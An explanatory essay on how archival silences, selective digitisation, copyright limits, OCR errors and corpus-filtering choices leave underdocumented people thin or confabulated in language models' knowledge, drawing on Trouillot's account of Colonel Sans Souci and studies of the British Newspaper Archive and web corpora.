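# How Gaps in the Historical Record Become Gaps in What Language Models Know

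## How power and chance shape the historical record

Large language models are computer programs that write text piece by piece, based on which pieces tend to follow which in enormous collections of existing text. Most of what they can state about the past comes from those collections. People and events that left few written records seldom or never appear there, so a model's answers about them tend to be thin, or fluent but wrong. Archivists call the missing part of the record archival silence, which the Society of American Archivists defines as a gap that comes from the "unintentional or purposeful absence or distortion of documentation". Archivists and historians were arguing about its causes long before large language models existed.

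Colonel Jean-Baptiste Sans Souci, an African-born officer in the Haitian Revolution (1791–1804), left few traces in the historical record for a man of his importance. In that war, enslaved people in the French Caribbean colony of Saint-Domingue overthrew slavery and then French rule, and founded Haiti. The Haitian anthropologist Michel-Rolph Trouillot pieced together Sans Souci's career from published memoirs, histories and catalogues in *Silencing the Past* (Trouillot, 1995), the starting point for much of the later writing on archival silence. By October 1791 Sans Souci commanded a rebel camp. He rose to run a military district under Toussaint Louverture, the revolution's leading general, and in the second half of 1802 he fought a guerrilla war that neither the French army nor the black officers then serving with it could end. The French commander wrote to Napoleon that he had lost 400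 men in one day's fighting against Sans Souci. Soldiers of Henry Christophe, Sans Souci's former superior and later king of northern Haiti, bayoneted him to death.

A model whose training text contains Trouillot's book, or pages that retell it, has material for that outline. It has none for the colonel's age, his family, or his face, of which no known portrait exists. Trouillot says only that he was "probably from the Congo." A bigger model would not fill these gaps, because either nobody recorded the details or nobody kept the records.

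Most underdocumented people have no historian like Trouillot to write about them. In *Critical Confabulation*, Sui, Duede and colleagues (2025) looked for some of these people in the Black Writing and Thought Collection, a digital archive of about 20,700 documents from the early 1700s onwards. They took names that occur only a few times there and searched for each one in the whole training text of OLMo-2, a model whose developers publish the text it learned from. They set aside names with a hundred or more matches and removed passing mentions by hand, which left 156 people whose names were rare or absent in that text. They had another model compile a timeline for each person, typically of six events, then hid one event and asked a range of models to guess it from the rest. The best model, a version of GPT-5, came close enough in meaning at most 59.7% of the time, where "close enough" depended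 on a similarity threshold that the researchers tuned for each model. Because the models were given the other events, the test measured inference, not what a model could state from the name alone.

Such gaps arise from pretraining, the stage at which a model does most of its learning. Developers assemble a pretraining corpus, which for current models contains trillions of tokens (words or parts of words) and consists largely of web pages, along with books, articles and computer code. They repeatedly give the model a stretch of this corpus, and the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, which is about 0.1 for a probability of 90% and about 4.6 for 1%. An automatic procedure then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output,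 in the direction that lowers the penalty.

A language model acquires facts as a side effect of training; nobody enters them directly. Thousands of pages put Toussaint Louverture's name near the words "Haitian Revolution", and parameters that link the two lower the model's penalty for wrong predictions on all of those pages. A name that occurs in three documents produces only a few small adjustments, which the adjustments for other text can swamp. Because training lowers the average penalty over the whole corpus, a mistake about that person barely raises that average. Researchers call a model's ability to state a fact from its parameters alone recall.

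A language model's parameters contain no list of what is missing. The model assigns probabilities to next tokens whatever the question, and after an unfamiliar colonel's name, the most likely tokens are the ones that usually follow colonels' names, such as a birthplace or a battle. The result can be a confabulation, a false statement that is fluent and specific. Later training teaches models to admit ignorance more often, but not reliably.

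An obscure subject can still be well documented. In Active History's *Did ChatGPT-4 attend my lecture?* (2023), a historian asked GPT-4 a question that few people could answer, about cinchona, the tree whose bark yields quinine, in nineteenth-century Ceylon. The model gave a reasonably accurate answer some of the time, which the historian credits to digitised botanical journals from the period, when botanists published a great deal. In the National Council on Public History's *Assessing the usefulness of ChatGPT in crafting interpretive content*, another historian asked for a caption to a slave pass from a Charleston archive, which had let an enslaved person move about the city. ChatGPT produced a sentence about the "resilience and strength" of those who had suffered. The historian's own caption explained that the pass was found with two others in a Book of Common Prayer that Daniel Horlbeck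 gave to a college in 1875. The comparison is uneven, because the prompt included none of these details and a person given the same prompt would have done little better, but it illustrates the generic text a model produces when neither the prompt nor its training text supplies particulars.

### Trouillot's four moments

Much of what a corpus lacks was missing from the historical record long before anyone built the corpus. Trouillot names four moments at which silences enter history: the making of sources, archives, narratives, and "retrospective significance", when people decide what mattered. He offers these moments as tools for analysis, warns that they overlap in practice, and argues that silences from different moments need different remedies. He also uses "silence" as a verb, writing that one silences a person "as a silencer silences a gun".

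The first written account of Sans Souci comes from an enemy. Gros, a minor French official whom the rebels had captured, spent one night in the colonel's camp in October 1791 and described him as a black slave and "a very bad lot". Much of the later record comes from French officers' letters and memoirs. The insurgents wrote little about themselves. Most could not read or write, and Trouillot adds in *An Unthinkable History*, another chapter of the same book, that their aims were too radical for anyone to set out in advance, so discourse always lagged behind what they did.

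Record-keepers can leave people out at this stage without malice. Caribbean planters under-reported the births of enslaved children, although births determined their future labour supply and they had no wish to hide them. Many infants died, and it was simpler to leave a sickly baby out of the register and add the child later if it lived. A child who died in the first months might therefore never appear in any record. Trouillot attributes the gap to the logic of the bookkeeping, and treats slavery and racism as the setting that made such bookkeeping possible.

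Trouillot illustrates how archives are made by counting entries in the papers of General Rochambeau, who took over the French command in Saint-Domingue. More than fifty concern Fressinet, a French general whom Trouillot considers a minor figure by anyone's standard. Eleven concern Christophe, and only one concerns Sans Souci, who forced both the French and their allies to change tactics in mid-campaign. This imbalance could arise without anyone suppressing records, because a commander's files consist largely of correspondence with his own officers, whatever their merits. The count also shows that a losing side can still be well represented in the archives, since the French lost the war.

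A shortage of sources explains only part of why historians neglected Colonel Sans Souci. Trouillot used only published sources to tell his story. From the late eighteenth century onwards, works in print recorded that Sans Souci had led slaves in the first uprising and held high rank under Louverture. Historians mostly mentioned him in passing, often without his rank, origin or first name. Language also limited who could write these histories. Most Haitians speak only Creole and could not read French, the language of most of the documents and books. The first full-length history in Haitian Creole was Trouillot's own, published in 1977.

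Christophe named his grandest palace, at Milot, Sans Souci. Writers in English traced the name to the palace Frederick the Great of Prussia had built at Potsdam some decades earlier. Christophe had also killed a colonel named Sans Souci, a coincidence his biographer Hubert Cole mentioned in half a sentence. Trouillot found a 1786 map showing the plantation where the colonel died next to the site of the palace, and he concludes that Christophe was ritually absorbing a dead enemy. The map is good evidence for the location, but his case for the motive rests on a Dahomean story of a ruler who built over a rival's body and on the presence of Dahomeans in Christophe's guard. A reader may reasonably find that only suggestive. Either way, the palaces now obscure the man. A name count like the one Sui and colleagues ran would class "Sans Souci" as thoroughly familiar to any model, because it cannot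 distinguish the colonel from the two palaces.

Trouillot applies retrospective significance to the whole Haitian Revolution as well as to one officer in it. He argues that Europeans at the time found a successful slave revolution unthinkable because of their ideas about race and slavery. When news of the uprising reached Paris, Jean-Pierre Brissot, a founder of an anti-slavery society, told the French assembly that it had to be false, because fifty thousand slaves could not act together so quickly, conceive of revolt unaided, or withstand French troops. In Trouillot's account, later historians repeated the pattern in two ways. General histories largely ignored the revolution. The Penguin *Dictionary of Modern History*, which starts in 1789, had no entry for Haiti or Saint-Domingue, and Eric Hobsbawm's history of the age of revolutions scarcely mentions it, though France lost more men there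 than at Waterloo. Specialists made the revolution seem banal by explaining each escape and riot separately (one slave was hungry, another had a cruel master) rather than as part of a larger event.

Haitian writers, as well as French ones, shaped what the historical record left out. Sans Souci's last campaigns were part of what Trouillot calls the war within the war, in which Creole officers, born in the Caribbean, fought African-born rebels. Urban and educated Haitians later saw that war as the one shameful episode in a glorious history. Beaubrun Ardouin, a nineteenth-century Haitian historian, detested Christophe but still sided with him against Sans Souci, and ended his account of their confrontation with the words "The Barbarian was defeated."

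Some of this is dated, because the literature on the revolution has grown considerably since 1995 and historians now openly challenge the habits Trouillot described. In a review of a new book on Moreau de Saint-Méry, a chronicler of colonial Saint-Domingue, Sepinwall (2024) takes up Trouillot's charge that modern scholars often accept enslavers' statements at face value. A model's training text will contain the newer work along with the older.

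### Keepers and shapers

For a long time, archivists described their role as passive. Hilary Jenkinson, whose 1922 manual trained generations of British archivists, held that they should guard whatever records an administration handed over and leave the selection to others. Twentieth-century governments then produced more paper than anyone could store. Archivists, led in the United States by Theodore Schellenberg, began to decide which records were worth keeping, a practice called appraisal, and so gained a say in what later generations could know.

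Joan Schwartz and Terry Cook argued in *Archives, Records, and Power* (2002) that archivists exercise power over memory each time they choose, describe or give access to records, and that a profession that calls itself neutral merely exercises that power without examining it. Cook later divided the profession's history into four paradigms (2013), which he called evidence, memory, identity and community. Archivists guard legal proof in the first, and by the last they decide what has value together with the communities the records concern.

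Not every gap in the archives results from an archivist's exercise of power. In his chapter on Malawi in *Archival Silences* (2021), edited by Moss and Thomas, Paul Lihoma reports that the national archives have not appraised or catalogued any consignment of government records from 1964 to 1990 because they lack the staff. This leaves a gap in what anyone can find, although no archivist decided to create it.

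How archivists describe records matters as much as which records they select. They organise records by provenance, meaning who made them, in what circumstances, and who has held them since. They keep each creator's records separate and in their original order, so that each paper can be read alongside its neighbours. More recent theorists want a broader view of who counts as a maker. Tom Nesmith's example is a fur trader's journal from 1802–1803, written on birchbark, a practice of the Indigenous communities among whom the trader lived and married. Even provenance in the traditional sense can be incomplete. The Rochambeau papers came to a Florida university through the auction house Sotheby's, but nobody has documented how Sotheby's got them.

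Catalogue labels can also be wrong or incomplete. In a catalogue of Ottoman records that Moss and Thomas cite, two English captains appear as "İslef Vekarper" and "İstfabak", and no one can now identify them. Karin Wulf of the John Carter Brown Library, writing for the American Historical Association (2024), found that her library's subject heading for women authors included neither Mary Wollstonecraft nor the Mexican poet Sor Juana Inés de la Cruz, although the library owned works by both. By contrast, she notes, the Massachusetts Historical Society has given the papers of President John Adams and his family their own scholarly edition and online search, which makes that family far more visible than the other people in the society's millions of items.

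In *Colonial Archives and the Arts of Governance* (2002), Ann Laura Stoler, a historian of Dutch colonial rule, asked scholars to move from "archive-as-source to archive-as-subject". A colonial file is evidence about the people it describes, but it is better evidence about what officials wanted to count and what they feared. Someone who reads the file only for facts will also absorb its categories. Davidson (2020) gives an example from his work as an archivist in New Zealand in *Silencing the past*, an essay that borrows Trouillot's title. The records of German Sāmoa fill many containers and discuss the Chinese plantation labourers at length, but they almost never name them. A man appears as "Kuli. No. 323", or simply as "Kuli". Davidson can recover some names by cross-checking scattered fragments, but a language model that learns from these records as running text learns the number instead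 of the name.

Verne Harris, who worked in South Africa's state archives through the end of apartheid, supplied the best-known image of how much goes missing. In *The Archival Sliver* (2002), he argues that even if archivists kept every record a country produced, they would have only a sliver of its experience, because most experience produces no record. Officials then destroy much of what was recorded, on purpose or by neglect, and archivists keep only a small part of the rest, so the reader gets "a sliver of a sliver of a sliver".

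While these writers ask how gaps in the record affect knowledge, Michelle Caswell, who co-founded a digital archive of South Asian American history, asked how they affect the people left out. She took the term symbolic annihilation from media scholars, who had used it in the 1970s for the way television omitted or trivialised women. In *Seeing Yourself in History* (2014), she applied it to communities that look for themselves in archives and find nothing, or a caricature. This harm is harder to measure than the loss of facts, and separate from it, since someone could know her family's history well and still suffer it.

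### Four kinds of absence

Trouillot's moments describe when a silence arises. Sorting gaps by what still exists makes it easier to judge what anyone can do about them.

| Kind of absence | What exists now | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Never recorded | No document, then or since | Infants whom Caribbean planters left off their registers |
| Recorded, then lost or destroyed | At best copies, or mentions elsewhere | Most of Malawi's government records from 1891 to 1919, which burned in a single fire |
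| Kept in the recorder's categories | A document that hides the person behind someone else's label | "Kuli. No. 323" |
| Withheld by choice | A record or a memory that its holders do not release | Collections that communities keep out of public archives |

Distinguishing events that were never recorded from those whose records were destroyed can matter a great deal. During the Second World War the Japanese military forced between 50,000 and 200,000 women into sexual slavery. Afterwards it destroyed most of the records, and for decades the state treated their absence as proof that nothing had happened. When Korean women's groups asked for an apology, the Japanese embassy answered that an investigation had found no evidence. According to Moss and Thomas, that reply led Kim Hak-sun to speak publicly in 1991 about what had happened to her. In January 1992 the historian Yoshimi Yoshiaki found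 army documents in a Japanese defence institute about the women's recruitment, and the government apologised the following year.

A surviving record can be more misleading than a missing one when it uses the recorder's own categories. The writer Naomi Wolf found the words "death recorded" beside the names of men convicted of sodomy at the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, and thought they had been executed. The phrase was legal jargon dating from 1823, and it meant that the judge had refrained from pronouncing a death sentence because he thought the man suitable for a pardon. The words were transcribed correctly, but understanding them required knowledge of the court's practices.

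When records are withheld, it matters who withholds them. Under President Banda, Malawi's archives were effectively shut from the late 1960s to the early 1980s, which served the government. The Australian novelist Patrick White protected himself by destroying the letters he received and urging his friends to destroy the ones he sent them. Because those letters were destroyed, they belong in the table's second row. Some communities regard keeping their records to themselves as a right over data about them, and an outsider's wish to fill the gap is not enough to decide whether the records should be shared.

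### Accident against power

An obvious objection to the theorists is that paper is fragile. Buildings catch fire, basements get damp, and cheap paper crumbles. Moss and Thomas and their contributors describe floods in Ottoman palaces, earthquakes in eastern Turkey, an 1882 fire in Sydney that destroyed many of the records of New South Wales, and whole runs of documents that officials sold as waste paper. Perhaps most gaps in the record are bad luck, and politically minded writers have read intention into them.

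Chance and power would leave different gaps in the record. If chance alone were responsible, gaps would depend on where records were kept and what they were made of. They would start and stop at the dates of disasters, affect people of high and low status alike within a collection, and shrink wherever copies were kept in several places. Some gaps do fit this pattern. Someone looking for a British soldier's First World War service record has about a 25% chance of finding it, mainly because German bombs burned the store in 1940, so a failed search is not evidence about the soldier himself. If power shaped the record, the same sorts of people should be missing from one collection after another, including collections that never burned. Examples include the single entry for Sans Souci in the Rochambeau papers and the unnamed labourers in the Sāmoan files.

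Power and chance also compound each other. Suppose survival depends only on luck, and every document has the soldier's one chance in four. A man mentioned once has a 25% chance of remaining in the record. For Christophe, with eleven mentions, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.75¹¹, or about 96%, and for Fressinet, with fifty, it is nearly 100%. This assumes that documents are lost independently, which isn't true of papers in the same box. But where documents are scattered, random losses turn a difference in how often people were written about into a difference in whether anyone can know they existed.

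What gets documented about people depends on what an administration wants from them, so the weak are not always missing from the record. The archivist Simon Fowler, quoted by Moss and Thomas, observes that until the First World War Western records were largely about the very rich and the very poor. The rich paid taxes and went to court, and the poor drew relief. People in between could leave few traces. One of the editors tried to trace the career of a British sergeant-major who also wrote books, and found little beyond census returns and his military career. Australian officials watched white convicts closely and collected much less on Chinese, Indian and Aboriginal people. The resulting records show people in the role that concerned the administration, such as pauper or convict, and seldom in any other.

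Accidents do more lasting damage when owners cannot afford repairs. Frederick the Great's successor began restoring the king's room at Potsdam the year Frederick died, and the palace is still standing and furnished. Christophe's palace at Milot began to decay the year he died, because the republicans who took over his kingdom did not want a monument to him. An earthquake in 1842 brought much of it down. When Trouillot wrote about it a century and a half later, its restoration was behind schedule, partly for lack of money.

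## How digitisation and copyright narrow the record again

A letter can survive fire, damp and archivists' culls and still never reach a language model, because a pretraining corpus holds only machine-readable text and most surviving records exist only on paper or film. Someone has to select each record, scan it, convert the image to text, catalogue it and release the result. Different people decide at each step, and some records drop out each time. The historian Zaagsma's *Digital History and the Politics of Digitization* describes digitisation as a selection from what was already a selection, and treats the whole process as political, from who controls a collection to who may look at it.

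### From the shelf to the corpus

Libraries, archives, companies and their funders choose what to digitise. They favour fragile items, popular ones, and whatever a government regards as part of the nation's story, so files that few people request tend to be left until later. Institutions seldom explain their choices. The Dutch programme Metamorfoze pays to digitise collections of national or international importance, but Zaagsma found no public account of how it judges importance. Funding also varies with national politics. Germany's national research funder has paid for much of the work on printed Jewish heritage there, while private institutions support most of the equivalent work in Poland. Commercial projects start with the libraries they can reach. Google began scanning books in 2004 with four American libraries and Oxford's, and by 2011 almost half the titles in Google Books were in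 English, according to El Louadi's *On the Preservation of Africa's Cultural Heritage* (2024).

Europe is the only region with systematic figures. In a 2017 survey, its heritage institutions reported that, on average, they had digitally reproduced 22% of their collections, still had to reproduce 54%, and saw no need to reproduce the remaining 24%. The nearest thing to a worldwide count is a UNESCO directory of digitised library collections, which closed in 2006. Of its 240 listed projects, 198 were in Europe and North America, 36 in Asia and the Pacific, three in Africa, three in Latin America and none in the Arab states. Institutions reported their own projects, and the directory counted projects rather than pages. It probably understates the regional difference in volume, because a huge project like the French national library's Gallica counts the same as a tiny one.

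Zaagsma (2023) points out in *‘Historical Research in the Digital Age’, Part 5* that the Global North has done most of the mass digitisation, while projects in the South tend to be small, targeted and more dependent on charities. In a small project, each choice of what to scan matters more. One South African project scanned material from the struggle against apartheid, and a critic whom Zaagsma cites complained that it told a one-dimensional story of repression and resistance, aimed mainly at American undergraduates. Scanning can also take archivists away from sorting and listing papers that nobody has yet described. The division between North and South is only rough, however. A 2016 report that Google commissioned ranked China and Indonesia highly for digitising archives and giving access to them.

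From the 1930s onwards libraries photographed newspapers and archives onto microfilm, and later digitisation projects often scanned the film because it was already available. These scans therefore reflect the earlier librarians' choices of what to film, and they reproduce scratches on the film. How well character recognition software turns scans into text depends on which scripts and handwriting styles it was trained to read. Some newspaper databases skip this step and offer only images, which add nothing to a text corpus.

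People can find digitised material only if it has been catalogued. In the same 2017 survey, European institutions had entered only 58% of their collections in a database, and Zaagsma considers this a more basic obstacle than the lack of scans. Catalogues also pass on old descriptions. During Indonesia's war of independence in the late 1940s, Dutch military intelligence seized many Indonesian papers. The Dutch National Archives still lists some of them under the heading "Republican gangs, terror, sabotage, etc." Inventories often go online long before the papers do, so a corpus may contain the intelligence service's label and none of the documents it describes.

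Owners and commercial partners control release, and many collections are not openly available. A crawler, the program that gathers web pages for a corpus, generally cannot reach pages that require a subscription. Sometimes there is a good reason to withhold material. The Berrutti Archive holds over three million microfilmed pages, mostly from Uruguay's military dictatorship (1973–1985). The country's human rights institution has authorised the public release of 175 page images for research, after a manual review to exclude sensitive personal information.

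### Checking the British Newspaper Archive against a list

Few digital collections come with a list of what they lack. *Whose news?* (Beelen, Lawrence and colleagues, 2025) provides one for the British Newspaper Archive, a website built from the British Library's holdings in partnership with the family-history company Findmypast. The site has over 92 million pages, but that is less than 20% of the library's newspapers.

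To find out what is missing, the researchers needed an outside list of the newspapers that once existed. They used *Mitchell's Newspaper Press Directory*, a guide for publishers and advertisers that first appeared in 1846 and came out annually from 1856. Its entries give details such as a paper's district, price and declared politics. The *Brackley Observer*, for example, was a Liberal paper and cost a penny-halfpenny. The project scanned the volumes published up to 1920, corrected a selection by hand, and linked the entries to the roughly 1,600 titles in the digital collection as it stood in 2021. Beelen and colleagues call this kind of comparison an Environmental Scan.

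The term bias-as-missingness refers to the share of the original press that nobody has digitised. By 2021 the collection included about 20% of the newspaper titles once printed in Britain. The digitised share falls almost continuously from about 1860, because publishers were founding papers faster than the digital sample grows, and it is lower for London than for the provinces. These figures count titles because the directories do not record how many issues each paper published, so they cannot show whether a digitised run is complete.

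Bias-as-divergence measures how far the mix of digitised papers departs from a target mix. Let p be the share of each political label among the digitised papers, q the share of each label in the target, and m the average of the two. The measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(p, q) = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ)

The score is 0 when the two mixes are identical and 1 when they have no label in common. A sample with 10% Liberal and 90% Conservative papers scores about 0.15 when compared with an even split.

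How biased a collection looks depends heavily on the mix it is compared with. If that is the mix in the directories, a collection with no Radical papers can look almost unbiased, because there were so few. But if the target is an equal share for every label, the same absence counts for a lot. The researchers report both measures, along with a compromise that gives small categories extra weight.

Compared with the directories, Liberal papers are over-represented by about ten percentage points for almost the whole period, and Conservative papers by less. Papers that stayed out of party politics are under-represented, generally by about five points. This affects Neutral titles in the third quarter of the nineteenth century and Independent titles most of all in the fourth. Yet these two groups together made up a third of all titles from 1860 and were the largest block by the 1890s. Radical papers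 are not under-represented compared with the directories, but they are compared with the other two targets, and the shortfall widens after the 1870s. Since these papers claimed to speak for the working-class majority, their small number in the directories is arguably a poor guide to their importance. Titles with no political label were also less likely to be digitised.

The researchers then sorted the titles by library identifier, a rough proxy for the order of digitisation, to see when the skew arose. Between 2004 and 2009, projects led by JISC, a body that serves British universities, scanned about two million pages. The publisher Gale led the next phase, followed by Findmypast. The early batches over-represented first Conservative and then Liberal papers. About a third of the way through, the share of Neutral papers rose steeply, and political bias fell as the collection grew. Beelen and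 colleagues link this change to a shift from academic users to people researching local and family history. They think the early skew was almost certainly unintended, because the curators wanted long-running, "serious" papers from different regions, and such papers tended to be aligned with a party.

This matters for a model because the papers covered different subjects. The words that best distinguish Conservative papers include "gentry", "earl" and "rector", while those for Liberal papers include "miner", "joiner" and "chapel". Independent papers stand out for farm words such as "dairy" and "cowhouse", so a shortage of them also means less text about small farming.

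The directories are an imperfect benchmark. Mitchell omitted several suffragette publications that the British Newspaper Archive now includes, and publishers exaggerated their papers' reach in their entries. Political labels were also inconsistent; the London *Morning Advertiser* gave five different ones within a few years. Even a scan of every newspaper would show Victorian Britain as editors, owners and advertisers saw it.

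Choices about scanning also affect what historians write. *What is Digital Global History Now?* (Toye, Swenson and colleagues, 2025) cites Ian Milligan's finding that citations of certain Canadian newspapers rose dramatically once those papers were digitised. Language models also train on histories, so when a newspaper isn't scanned, a corpus can lack both its text and the quotations from it that would have appeared in history books.

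### The thin decades after 1930

In the United States, copyright on older published works generally lasts 95 years, so another year's worth of books becomes free to copy each January. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), which describes a corpus of public-domain and openly licensed text, says that books published before 1929 were free to copy in 2024. By 2026, the boundary had moved to the end of 1930. In the 1990s, people began posting text directly to the web, where developers now gather it in bulk, although much of it is also in copyright. Between these dates are some six decades of print, much of which is neither free nor online. Google Books and HathiTrust, a shared store of library scans, hold many of these books but show readers only snippets or nothing. Some works from this period are free to copy, such as American works from before 1964 whose owners never renewed their copyright. Copyright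 may already have affected the record of British newspapers, where the digital sample shrinks faster after 1900 than the press itself did. Beelen and colleagues suggest tighter copyright as one possible reason.

*Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025) notes that the overwhelming majority of books are still in copyright, and that corpus builders want newer books than those that are free to use, because old books can reflect a culture vastly different from today's. Some developers have used copyrighted books anyway. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) reports that Meta trained the first three generations of its Llama models on Books3, a collection that includes books in copyright. Copyright therefore leaves fewer books from the middle decades in training data, but does not exclude them entirely.

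Like the loss of paper records, gaps in digitisation and copyright restrictions do the most damage to the record of people who were rarely mentioned. Someone who appeared only in a local newspaper or union newsletter in 1955 may stay out of reach until that publication enters the public domain in the United States at the start of 2051, and can be found then only if somebody has kept a copy.

### Errors in reading the page

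Most of the older text that is free to use has passed through optical character recognition (OCR), software that turns an image of a page into characters. The Common Pile uses existing OCR output from the Internet Archive and the Library of Congress, including any errors in it. Researchers usually report OCR errors as a character error rate, which is the number of characters one would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the output, divided by the length of the true text.

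In British newspapers, text-recognition errors vary with a paper's price and politics. When Beelen and colleagues listed the words most distinctive of each group of papers, 42.5% of the Liberal list were recognition errors such as "yeeterday", against 1.5% of the Conservative list. The figure was 38% for papers costing a penny or less and under 1% for more expensive ones. These are shares of distinctive words and do not measure the overall error rate, which is surely much lower. The researchers suspect that cheap paper and ink are the cause but have not tested this. Toye and colleagues also report that recognition is worse for cheap mass-market papers, and that digital collections tend to under-represent them.

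Handwriting is harder for software to read than print, and some languages are far harder than others. In *CHURRO*, Semnani, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gathered almost 100,000 transcribed historical pages in 46 groups of languages and trained a small model to read them. They scored each system by how closely its output matched the correct text, with 100% for a perfect match. Their model scored 82.3% on print and 70.1% on handwriting, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best commercial model they tested, scored 80.9% and 63.6%.

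| Historical material | CHURRO's similarity score |
|---|---|
| English print | 91.0% |
| English handwriting | 84.0% |
| Hebrew handwriting | 42.3% |
| Khmer handwriting | 25.7% |
| Sanskrit print | 93.1% |
| Sanskrit handwriting | 21.5% |

Each score comes from only 30 test pages, so small differences mean little, but the drop from printed to handwritten Sanskrit is large enough to matter. Training on transcribed pages raised the model's average handwriting score by 27.2 points, which suggests that part of the problem is a shortage of hand-transcribed pages. The collection has no such pages in any language native to Africa. English is better served. *Quid est VERITAS?* (2026) cites error rates of 5–7% on English manuscripts of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. It also cites an experiment in which a language model corrected recognised text from nineteenth-century British newspapers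 and cut the errors by 54.5%, though later attempts in several languages had mixed results.

Text-recognition systems do worst on minority scripts, even when the page is clean. *GlotOCR Bench* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2026) tested fourteen systems on images of sentences in 158 scripts and counted how many sentences each system transcribed with an error rate of 5% or less. The best system managed 95.3% of sentences in the Latin alphabet and 82.7% across nine other common scripts, such as Arabic and Cyrillic. No system exceeded 7.7% across the remaining 148, which include Ethiopic, Khmer and Sinhala, scripts used by tens of millions of people. Telling GPT-4.1 which script and characters to expect made no difference for 125 of the 149 scripts in that part of the test. The images were made with computer fonts, so real scans would probably be harder. The test did not include the strongest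 models of late 2026, which may do better.

On average, 68.4% of the systems' outputs were text in the wrong script, and only 6% were empty. Gujarati, for instance, came out in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi.

Newer recognition software makes fewer errors, but they are harder to spot. Older programs mostly misread shapes and produce non-words like "yeeterday". Vision-language models, which combine image recognition with a language model, also draw on which words are likely to come next. In *When Low CER is Not Enough*, Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026) ran both kinds on the 175 Berrutti images. A version of Qwen 3.6 had the lowest median error rate of the vision-language models, 1.72%, but its mean was 11.17% because it failed badly on a few pages. Tesseract, a widely used older program, had a median of 11.86%.

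The vision-language models also added names to lists of people, replaced one person or country with another, and filled unreadable patches with plausible words despite instructions to mark them as illegible. The substitutions mostly occurred where the page was clear. A wrong eight-letter surname on a page of 2,000 characters adds at most 0.4 percentage points to the error rate, but in an archive that people use to identify victims of state violence, the surname may be the only thing they need. These confabulations enter the text before any training on it begins, and nothing in the finished transcript distinguishes a name the software supplied from one a clerk typed.

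Spoken sources have to go through all of this too, but someone has to record them first. According to Zaagsma, new African states built their national archives mainly on the papers of colonial administrations, while oral traditions preserved much of people's own knowledge outside them. The African Oral Narratives digital library now holds some of it, in life histories, folklore and songs from Ethiopia, Ghana and South Africa. The historian Cassandra Mark-Thiesen, who contributed to the discussion that Toye and Swenson convened, has worked with Liberia's public broadcaster since 2018 to save its television programmes from 1980 to 1991. They have digitised close to 200 hours. Toye calls broadcasts of this kind "historical dark matter", because historians still cite newspapers instead, which are easier to search. A text corpus can include only what somebody transcribes from the tapes, and a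 transcript leaves out pauses and tone of voice.

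## How the builders of training corpora choose text

Small teams of engineers usually decide which of the public, machine-readable pages a model will learn from. Because there are billions of pages, they leave most of the choosing to rules and classifiers (programs that sort documents into categories). *An archival perspective on pretraining data* (Desai, Pasquetto and colleagues, 2024) compares this work with appraisal, the archivist's choice of which records to keep, and describes pretraining corpora as informal archives.

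Corpus builders resemble archivists only in part. Archivists document provenance, while most corpora carry little or no information about who wrote a text or why. Corpus builders also judge a document mainly by whether it will improve the model's test scores, which archivists do not consider. When an archivist refuses a document, the only copy can end up destroyed, but a web page that a filter drops stays online. Corpora also preserve some text by accident. Google researchers made the corpus C4 from a single web crawl of April 2019, and so many people have copied it that it will probably outlive many of the pages in it.

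Desai and colleagues set out who built several well-known corpora and what record the builders left:

| Corpus | Builders | How they judged quality | What they published about their choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebText | Researchers at OpenAI | Kept pages that users of the forum Reddit had linked to, if the post had at least three upvotes | A list of the most common web domains; OpenAI never released the corpus |
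| The Pile | Volunteers who later formed the non-profit EleutherAI | Cleaned web pages with an off-the-shelf tool and took other collections unfiltered | Descriptions of each collection, and code for some of them |
| Dolma | Researchers at the non-profit Allen Institute for AI | Applied rules, several of them from earlier corpora | Many of their decisions, and code to repeat them |

Small teams usually build training corpora, though more than a thousand researchers worked on BigScience's ROOTS corpus. Because builders copy one another's methods, a few people's early choices affect many later corpora. Builders also document these choices less than they used to. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and found that most recent ones describe their filtering of harmful text in generic terms, if at all. It found no mention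 of such filtering in the reports on GPT-4, Claude or DeepSeek-V3.

Klein, Martin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Provocations from the Humanities for Generative AI Research* that no dataset can be representative, and that builders should describe the perspective their data encodes instead of seeking a neutral one. To do this, they need to know what each step of building the corpus removes.

### Crawling and language identification

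Most open corpora start from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that regularly copies a large part of the web and publishes the result. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) found that servers in the United States hosted 51.3% of a sample of 175,000 pages from C4. Pakistan and Nigeria, with tens of millions of English speakers each, hosted 0.06% and 0.03% of the American number. Server location is at best a rough guide to where a page comes from, since a Nigerian newspaper may rent space in Virginia, but such cases can't explain all of a gap of more than a thousand to one.

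A site's owner can ask crawlers to stay away by listing them in a file called robots.txt, which Common Crawl obeys. In 2024 the Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group that audits training data, estimated that such requests had closed off about 5% of C4's tokens within a year, but more than 28% of its most actively maintained sources. Blocking therefore seems to remove professional sites, such as newspapers, faster than neglected ones. People who appear online only in a local paper's back issues could be missing from the corpus entirely if that paper blocks crawlers. Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) point out in *AboutMe* that exclusion isn't always a harm, because some writers do not want their work used for training.

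Next, software estimates which language each page is in. According to *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), 24.3% of raw Common Crawl pages pass as English. Most of the rest are in other languages, but some are English pages that the software misclassifies. Lucy and colleagues collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, used that page to work out who ran each site and where, and ran ten common filters on another page from the same site. One widely used language identifier, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from a site in Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Pages from Asia still scored lowest on all four language identifiers after the researchers controlled for topic and length.

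The researchers found two reasons why some pages get low scores as English. Some pages mix English with another language, and the software sometimes mistakes the names of people, places and products for foreign text. A village history written in English but full of Tamil names, for example, could score low. The researchers found no significant link between a country's wealth and its pages' scores, so poverty alone does not explain the low scores.

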